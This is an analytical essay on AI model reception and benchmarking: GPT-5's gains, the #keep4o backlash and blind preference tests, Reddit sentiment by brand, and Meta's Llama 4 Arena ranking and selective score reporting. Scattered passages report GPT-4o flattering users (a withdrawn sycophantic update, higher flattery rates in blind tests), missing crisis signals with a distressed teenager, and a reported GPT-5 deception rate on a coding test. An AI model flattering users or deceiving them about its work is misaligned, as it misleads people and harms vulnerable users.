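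Most of the gain since GPT-4 came before GPT-5, with o3, whose time horizon was about 17 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times as long as o3's. Models had also come out between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but ChatGPT was only a few months old when GPT-4 was released, and most users had started with GPT-3.5. Its horizon was 36 seconds, so they saw roughly an eightfold gain in a single release. That was much smaller than the full gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but over five times as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5.

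### What the name led people to expect

OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier model. Lee argued that o1, announced in September 2024, should probably have had it, because o1 was a dramatic improvement over earlier models. Epoch AI's index supports this. The full version of o1, released that December, scored 13.9 points more than the GPT-4o of May 2024, and GPT-5's gain over o1 was about half as large. Obsolete made a similar case for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, months before releasing it.

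According to Lee, GPT-4.5 was the model everyone had expected to be GPT-5. It was much larger than GPT-4 and trained with far more computing power, but its performance was so disappointing that OpenAI gave it a lesser number when it came out in February 2025. OpenAI still needed to release something called GPT-5 but had nothing that could meet expectations, so it used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a simpler product.

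If OpenAI had followed Lee's advice, the models, their release dates and their scores would have been the same. But people would probably have remembered 2024 as the year of a great leap, and the August 2025 release, under a name such as GPT-5.5, as a solid update. It would have been harder to claim that progress had stalled.

A version number is a marketing decision. Companies may use a new whole number because a model is much better, because the product has changed or because customers have waited long enough. Marcus admitted that he had been wrong to think OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable. Many people seem to have assumed the same, and took a modest model as a sign that OpenAI could do no better.

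### Where the sceptics had a point

OpenAI promised larger gains than GPT-5 delivered. The model led o3 only narrowly on Epoch AI's index. It was also tested on real research and engineering problems that had held up OpenAI's staff, and it solved 2% of them, no more than o3, according to the OpenAI safety document cited in TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5*.

GPT-5 also failed to lead its rivals on some independent tests. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford reported that the model did not beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2, which test reasoning with abstract puzzles, and that it roughly tied Google's and xAI's models on graduate-level science questions. Its lead on a test of research skills was within the margin of error. *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT-5* noted that the model led at launch on other tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert questions from many fields, and SWE-bench Verified, a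 programming test. So GPT-5 was among the best models, but it did not stand out from the others as GPT-4 had.

Newport was also right that making models bigger was no longer enough. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the index does not support his conclusion that large improvements were over. The best models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the best reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

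He had better grounds for saying the new gains were narrower. Obsolete agreed that the largest recent advances were in technical subjects such as mathematics and programming, where most people could not see them. METR's tasks come from much the same area. Someone who used ChatGPT to draft letters or talk over a problem could truthfully say that GPT-5 was no cleverer than GPT-4o, and Zvi thought the same of its default version in typical use. The claim that progress had stalled for those uses would have been much easier to defend than the broader one in the headlines.

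### Did progress stall afterwards?

When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best score on the full set of questions was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but tools are unlikely to account for most of the 66-point difference.

Scores on Epoch AI's index also kept rising. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, ten months after GPT-5 and 12.5 points above it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is seven times GPT-5's horizon. Lee had suspected that reasoning models, too, might be approaching diminishing returns. Both this and the idea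 that language models would not get much better for a while were wrong as forecasts for the following year.

From August 7 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, the best score on the index rose by only 0.3 points, so it would have been easy to believe that progress had stalled. Gemini 3 Pro then raised the best score by 2.8 points in one day. Even during rapid progress, the best score can barely change for three months, so a pause of that length is weak evidence of a plateau.

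These later results refute the forecast, but they alone do not show how much GPT-5 improved on earlier models. If GPT-5 had only matched o3 on every test and all later models had turned out as they did, Fable 5.2 would still have scored 74.2%. The sceptics would have been wrong about the future but right about GPT-5. A large advance can also come just before a real plateau. Measuring GPT-5's improvement requires testing it and its predecessors on the same tasks, and those tests show a small gain over o3 and a very large one over GPT-4.

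## Attachment to GPT-4o and what blind comparisons showed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many of GPT-5's angriest critics said they had lost a companion. Their complaint was not about the new model's intelligence, so benchmarks that show how much it improved on earlier models don't address it. GPT-4o scored 21 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, yet people were still campaigning to get it back more than a year later. Several groups have tested whether people prefer GPT-4o's answers when they don't know which model wrote them.

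### Removal, return and retirement

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, while others felt a more personal loss. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one person wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Within days, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and wrote that attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

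GPT-4o returned only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), and even they did not always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in late September that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. A subscriber who complained that GPT-4o had turned cold may therefore have been reading another model's answers.

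On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that users' feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates GPT-4o's following because most users could not choose it. If 5% of users had paid subscriptions (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Platformer put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week in August 2025, and if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 350,000 people. But 2% is far from a majority of subscribers, even allowing for people's tendency to stay with the default.

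GPT-4o stayed available longer outside the ordinary ChatGPT app. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that developers could still use it through the API, although OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest snapshot on October 23. By then, supporters had flooded Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints that the new models had become stupid. One of them, BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret. A thread on OpenAI's community forum gives GPT-4o's shutdown date as January 14, 2027.

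### What the campaigners said they had lost

Much of the evidence about the campaigners' reasons comes from posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work and other practical purposes. Both percentages include the 6.3% of posts that expressed attachment and dependence, so about two thirds expressed neither.

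The two kinds of loss often appeared in the same post. Of the 192 posts about practical dependence, 93 (48%) also expressed attachment, twice the rate among the other posts. One user described GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business". Another had named their GPT-4o companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Other users objected mainly to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Lai found demands about users' rights in 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that used strongly coercive terms such as "forced", compared with about 15% of the rest. The size of this difference is uncertain because the sample is so small, but it suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. OpenAI could have avoided that anger without changing GPT-5, by leaving GPT-4o in the menu.

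Wu examined a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Among the posts with reasons, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of GPT-4o's answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings. Among posts that made a demand, slightly more asked OpenAI to account for its decisions than asked for access to GPT-4o.

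These percentages are rough, because Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and has not finished checking the classifications. In a check of 200 posts, a human's labels agreed only moderately with the majority label from five AI models for several of the reasons.

The results also depend heavily on which posts a researcher collects and what counts as attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts, mostly from X, written in the two days after the removal. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Even the English figure is well above Lai's 27%, although both samples are in English, largely from the same website and from almost the same week.

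Even a large sample of #keep4o posts cannot show how many ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o, because people who liked GPT-5 or noticed no difference had no reason to use the hashtag. A few people who post often can also skew the percentages. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, with an average of about four posts each, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, with about ten each. The posts were also written for an audience, so some people may have exaggerated their grief and others may have been too embarrassed to mention it.

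### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Days after the launch, Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a double-blind test of the campaigners' claim that GPT-4o was better to talk to. It funded the test itself and paid 490 people to write prompts on subjects where personality matters, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation. They compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5's non-reasoning chat model in 850 conversations. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties.

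Leaving out ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of the comparisons in Surge AI's test. If people had no preference overall, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 13% of the time. Surge AI concluded that evaluators had "a clear preference for GPT-4o", but the result is better evidence that the two models were close on subjects chosen to bring out GPT-4o's strengths.

Individual users can have strong preferences even when the average result is close. If half of all users strongly preferred GPT-4o and the other half strongly preferred GPT-5, a blind test would end in a tie, but replacing one model with the other would anger half the users. Some evaluators' comments suggest such differences in taste. One felt that GPT-4o had sensed their emotional state as a friend would, while another found its praise unnecessary.

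Measuring one person's preference takes repeated votes from that person. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous developer's website let visitors choose between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then showed which they had preferred. Among people who posted their results, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post. Short tests can also show a strong preference by chance. Someone who picks at random will favour one model by at least 4 to 1 in 37.5% of five-round tests, and by at least 14 to 6 in about 12% of twenty-round tests.

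The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, since otherwise it would have been too easy to tell them apart. But this also removed some of the differences that people cared about. A user who missed GPT-4o's long replies, for example, could not vote for them on this site.

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, tested the models on a more specific task. For 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, they collected two popular human replies and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. 161 people with jobs such as teacher, counsellor or fitness coach rated the replies without knowing their source. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality, including effectiveness and warmth, but raters also found it slightly more concerned with pleasing the person than with giving objective guidance.

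The paper's summary states that GPT-4o "beat GPT-5 on all metrics except sycophancy", which sounds stronger than the results. The two models were nearly tied when raters ranked the replies by overall effectiveness. GPT-4o did better when raters considered long-term benefit, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The raters also identified GPT-4o's replies as AI-written more often than GPT-5's, which weakens the claim that GPT-4o was the only model that still felt human.

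Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by which of two answers people choose during their own conversations. Scale AI also sells data and evaluation services, so like Surge AI it benefits when companies believe that benchmarks miss what human judges notice. The published ranking does not include GPT-4o, but it is relevant to the complaint that GPT-5 was unpleasant to talk to. GPT-5 Chat, the non-reasoning model in ChatGPT, shared first place. GPT-5's reasoning model came 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high.

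GPT-5 does better on most capability tests when it thinks for longer. Here, more thinking lowered its rank, although the pattern is weaker in Scale AI's ranking without style adjustment, where it placed 18th, 18th and 20th. Scale AI then asked people to write prompts to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with 11 of 12 opponents, including the older o3. Scale AI notes that OpenAI had optimised this model for programming and agentic work, so it may have been the wrong model for chat. The result still shows that capability and perceived quality can move in opposite directions.

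Blind tests also have to use the right version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI changed the model behind that name several times. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users too much. According to Wu, OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT used, and the newest snapshot dates from November 2024. Developers could reach the later version only through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed in February 2026. Surge AI used that alias, so its test came closest to the model people had lost. Anyone who repeats the test now with a snapshot will be testing an older GPT-4o.

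### Whether newer models had lost their empathy

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure empathy, the quality that many campaigners said had gone. They wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each ten messages long, and ran every conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were not significant.

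Other qualities did change. The score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The largest gaps came in the middle of particular conversations. In one, with a 17-year-old in acute distress who had self-harmed, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With five runs per model, these figures are imprecise, but the failure is serious and users could easily miss it, because a person in distress who found GPT-4o comforting would not know that another model might have recognised the danger sooner.

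The finding about empathy is less secure than the title suggests. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o. The empathy scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for differences. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and no human checked its scores. The judge assessed whether a reply recognised and validated the user's feelings, which a model can do equally well in a familiar, playful voice or a stiff one.

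Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more in quality. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. o4-mini's varied more than either, yet it inspired no comparable campaign. Keeman and Keeman reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, but it was available in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o.

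### How far attachment distorted people's judgement

The campaigners were right that the default behaviour had changed, in ways that a test of mathematics or programming would miss. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be less effusive and use fewer emojis. After the backlash, OpenAI promised to make the model warmer. Surge AI's evaluators, who did not know the models' names, reported problems with flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's, and more often found GPT-4o emotionally intelligent.

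People who judged the answers blind were almost evenly divided, so anyone who expected nearly everyone to find GPT-4o better company was wrong. Surge AI's evaluators thought more than half of the responses from both models sounded robotic, although GPT-4o did better.

Neither Surge AI nor Kumar and colleagues set out to test people from the campaign, so how far attachment affected the campaigners' judgement is unknown. Suppose a supporter chose GPT-4o nine times out of ten when the names were visible. If that fell to half the time when the names were hidden, the supporter would be responding to the name, but if it stayed at nine out of ten, they would be showing a preference for its answers. The holiday-planning experiment suggested that labels can affect satisfaction, but the campaigners had spent months learning how GPT-4o tended to respond and may have noticed differences that a paid evaluator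 would miss in a short test.

Some of their loss did not depend on the quality of the answers. A writer who had spent a year working out how to prompt GPT-4o would have to start again with GPT-5, even if both wrote equally well. The writer could reasonably prefer GPT-4o for that reason, but would be wrong to claim that GPT-5 is therefore less capable. One person Lai quotes made no such claim, saying, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

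Critics went too far in the other direction when they treated the campaign as proof that GPT-4o was harmful. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one such argument, that the model catered so well to people's preferences that its users resisted its retirement. The blind tests support the claim that GPT-4o flattered people more. But customers also protest when companies withdraw ordinary products, so a protest doesn't prove that the model manipulated anyone.

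### How Reddit users reacted to rival brands

GPT-5's reception was one of the worst of any major release, but other companies' models provoked strong reactions for different reasons. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products, written between October 2022 and December 2025. Among posts that mentioned a single AI model or brand, a language model rated 38% negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. OpenAI's forums supplied 68% of all the posts collected, so these figures mostly reflect how people write about OpenAI.

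The trends differed between companies. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, and posts about Google also became more negative. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, and the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. The data end before the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also compared posts about each company before and after its releases.

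| Release | Change in positive share | Change in negative share | Subjects that became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points | Programming and automation |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Removed features, declining performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, unreliability, human-like personality |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Failed access, censorship, comparisons with rivals |

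Claude 4's success was partly due to Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic made generally available at the same time. Many of the favourable posts were about using it. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release with an unfavourable shift, as the negative share rose by 6.4 points. Its snapshot is dated August 5, 2025, the day the first of that summer's serving bugs began, so some of the complaints may have been about the bugs.

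People discussing Grok 3 were often judging its maker. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had promised an AI that would be "maximally truth-seeking". Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Musk came up throughout the discussion, as the source of that expectation, in arguments over censorship and as a political figure. Posts became both more positive and more negative, and fewer were neutral, but a post attacking Musk can count as a negative post about Grok even if its author has never used the model. These findings don't show that people's politics changed how good Grok's answers seemed to them. Testing that would take an experiment that hid the brand from some of the judges.

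DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, had the most negative shift of all, even though many people admired its engineering and low price. So many wanted to try it that they met errors and downtime, and some objected that it refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Posts that mentioned only DeepSeek rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, so nearly all the later posts were additional ones, many of them probably by new users. Suppose that 30% of the original 119 posts were negative, and that the same regulars wrote another 119 posts after the release with the same share. If 47% of the other 2,134 were negative, the overall share would be

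(119 × 0.30 + 2,134 × 0.47) / 2,253 = 46%

This is a rise of 16 points, as large as the real one, without a single regular changing their mind.

### Why sentiment is a poor measure of capability

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released much more capable models between 2023 and 2025, but sentiment worsened for two of them and improved for the third. Sentiment toward OpenAI fell even though its models improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, so sentiment doesn't measure capability. Some of OpenAI's decline could be due to rising standards, like those of Chatbot Arena voters, a change in who posts, or anger about prices, limits and removed models.

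Expectations can also make even a popular model look like a failure at first. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between promise and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest increase they found in any subject around a release. People had seen real-time voice and video demonstrated but could not yet use them. Fifteen months later, users mourned the same product as irreplaceable.

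A sudden change in sentiment is still a good reason to look for a cause. The reaction to GPT-5 followed a real change in behaviour and the removal of models that people used. But a higher share of negative posts could also result from an outage, a new price or a dispute about the owner, none of which changes what the model can do.

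## Llama 4 and the selection of favourable results

Blind votes are a better guide than Reddit posts to how much people like a model's answers, but companies still choose which models to enter and which scores to advertise. On April 5, 2025, Meta launched Llama 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, and promoted it with the score of a version the public could not download.

### Second place and 32nd place

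Meta released two models that day, Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on the blind-voting site LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena). The rating put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Users soon noticed that the downloadable Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on Arena's site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It had fallen to 35th by the end of the month.

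Presentation explains some of the difference. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when Arena adjusted its ratings for the length and formatting of answers. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so voters probably liked other things about it too.

Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was franker in a podcast interview that April (Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*), saying it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He gave this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks, and added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a great model but ranked well below the top. That is a reasonable criticism of the leaderboard, but Meta had made its own ranking a main point of the announcement.

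Meta did call the version experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta had not made clear that the score was for a different version from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and promised to change its rules.

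The experimental version deserved its rating, because voters did prefer its answers, but using that rating to advertise a different model was misleading. A developer who chose Maverick for a chatbot because it ranked second in the world would have got a different model, which ranked 32nd.

### The rumour about test sets

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The writer claimed to have resigned because Meta's leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training. Training on the test questions can raise a model's score without making it better at the tasks the benchmark is meant to measure. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained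 on test sets "simply not true". An anonymous post is weak evidence, and nothing Meta has since admitted confirms the accusation.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This differs from training on the test. If one variant scores 90 for conversation and 70 for mathematics, and another scores 75 and 85, a table of the best figures will show 90 and 85, although neither variant achieves both. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, so his account calls for some caution, but it fits what happened on Arena.

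### Private tests before the launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how companies used Arena. It combined data from about 2 million votes with records of 243 models from 42 providers. The lead authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the 2023 reply about GPT-4 and prime numbers, also worked on the paper.

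Arena lets companies test unreleased models under invented names. To count them, Singh and colleagues opened 5,864 comparisons on the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to identify themselves. Their replies identified 27 anonymous models on the main leaderboard as Meta's. Another 16 Meta models appeared on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private models and Amazon had 7.

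The count is approximate. Models' replies about who made them can be wrong, and a few of the identifications rest on only one or two replies. The count may also be too low, because the replies of another 14 private models never named a maker. Either way, Meta had plenty of variants to choose from in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, and it did not have to publish the scores of those it didn't choose.

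### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants of a model, each with a true rating of μ. Each variant's score is μ plus a random error, because different visitors ask different questions and vote differently. The highest score is therefore μ plus the largest of the N errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest of many is usually well above zero.

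The largest error is below x only if all N errors are. The probability of this is

Φ(x/σ)^N

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. Averaging over the whole distribution gives the expected size of the largest error.

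| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | With σ = 10 rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 |

If each score has a standard error of 10 points, a company that tested 27 equally good variants and announced only the best score would expect to report a gain of about 20 points without having improved anything. An error of that size is realistic. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard error on Arena is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

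A model that leads another by d points on Arena should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. For a 20-point lead, that is 53%, a difference few users would notice. The lead matters more for the model's rank, because many models have similar scores.

The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good. If they differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, which gives its score a standard error of about 6.3 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the best of 27 will be about 42 points above the average. Real differences account for 20²/21², or 91%, of the variance, so on average 38 of the 42 points are real and 4 are luck. The company has found a variant that Arena's voters prefer, though it may be no better at anything else.

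### The argument over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind. A summary in their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text gives 50 points for 20. Arena replied that these figures did not apply to its site, because they depended on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the variants would differ. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between the variants, and that helping a company find its best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

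Arena estimated that identical variants would produce a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The exact multiplier of 2.25 gives about 14. The two estimates therefore differ by only about three points when both assume identical variants, and the gain from luck alone is far below 100 points.

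Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the scores were not meaningfully different, because their margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 21 points either way, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But a company allowed to publish only the 1069 would still benefit from chance. In a second trial, two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

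Arena also argued that the bias disappears quickly because people keep voting after the release. The new votes played no part in choosing the model, so they do correct the score, but more slowly if Arena keeps the old votes. If it pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after, about 60% of the original bias remains.

Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the 27 variants scored, so outsiders cannot calculate how much luck contributed to the 1417, though it was probably a small part. In Cohere's trials, a 17-point range covered four models and a 38-point range covered nine, so gaining 13 to 20 points by luck might move a model a few places. A fall from second to 32nd requires a real difference between the two versions, which Meta acknowledged.

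### Unequal access and the new rules

Companies also learn from the votes and questions that their models receive on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their sample, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons in a day, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

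Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8% as the paper had implied. The 8.8% figure covers only models that Singh and colleagues classed as fully open source. Including models that only have downloadable weights raises their estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data to find out whether it helps. They tested the copies on 500 difficult questions from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, and the copy with the most won 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge and 500 fixed questions cannot stand in for its voters, so the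 size of the gain on the real site is unknown. But the result supports Zuckerberg's remark that a team can tune a model for the leaderboard without making it better in general.

The two sides also disagreed about who could run private tests. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and inferred that Arena had told only certain companies about the option. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the published policy had not been clear. Arena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's place on the leaderboard.

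The rules have since become stricter. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models starting in June 2025 and the release of all votes behind the leaderboard starting in July. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, a company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can retest it. Arena treats scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

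These rules should prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode, but a company can still test several variants in private, pick the best, and leave the other results unpublished. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones.

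### Other choices in a launch table

Most launch announcements include a table or chart comparing the new model with older ones and with rivals. Even if every figure is correct, the comparison can exaggerate the difference because the company chooses what to compare.

A company releasing a model decides which benchmarks to include. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, and reported good results on a test that requires finding a piece of information hidden in a long text. This is much easier than understanding how the parts of a long document fit together. The Decoder reported that the Llama 4 models struggled with tasks involving long texts.

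The choice of rivals matters as much. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that it was still training, and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests of science and mathematics. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had a case for leaving those three out, because they were reasoning models and Behemoth was not. At one point its post claimed the lead only among "non-reasoning models". But a customer looking for the best model at mathematics would still have wanted to know that the reasoning models did better.

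A rival's score also depends on its settings. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Meta reported 95.0% for Behemoth and 82.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched off. Anthropic had reported 96.2% with it on, so changing that one setting would have put Claude ahead.

Companies can also count attempts differently. In February 2025, xAI published a chart showing Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Grok's top score came from generating 64 answers to each question and taking the most common one, but the chart showed o3-mini-high's result for a single attempt. TechCrunch reported that Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high when each had one attempt. Taking the most common answer can help a lot. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the right answer will have an outright majority among 64 attempts about 93% of the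 time.

The harness can make a similar difference. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that the model, at high reasoning effort, solved 39% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a publicly available harness, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. If a company tested its own model in a harness built for that model and an equally good rival in a generic harness, it could report a gap of 22 points.

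A chart can also misrepresent correct numbers. At the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores in which the bar for GPT-5 without thinking, at 52.8%, was taller than the bar for o3, at 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, which had scored 30.8%. Anyone who looked only at the bars would have thought GPT-5 was far better than o3, even with thinking turned off.

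The chart error was probably careless. Another chart in the same presentation showed GPT-5 with a deception rate of 50.0% on a coding test, but OpenAI's written announcement gave 16.5%. A company trying to mislead people is unlikely to have tripled the reported deception rate of its own new model. Altman called the charts a "mega chart screwup". A more common way to make a difference look larger is to start the axis above zero. If the axis starts at 70%, the bar for a score of 75% is two and a half times as tall as the bar for 72%.

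### Why companies choose the flattering figure

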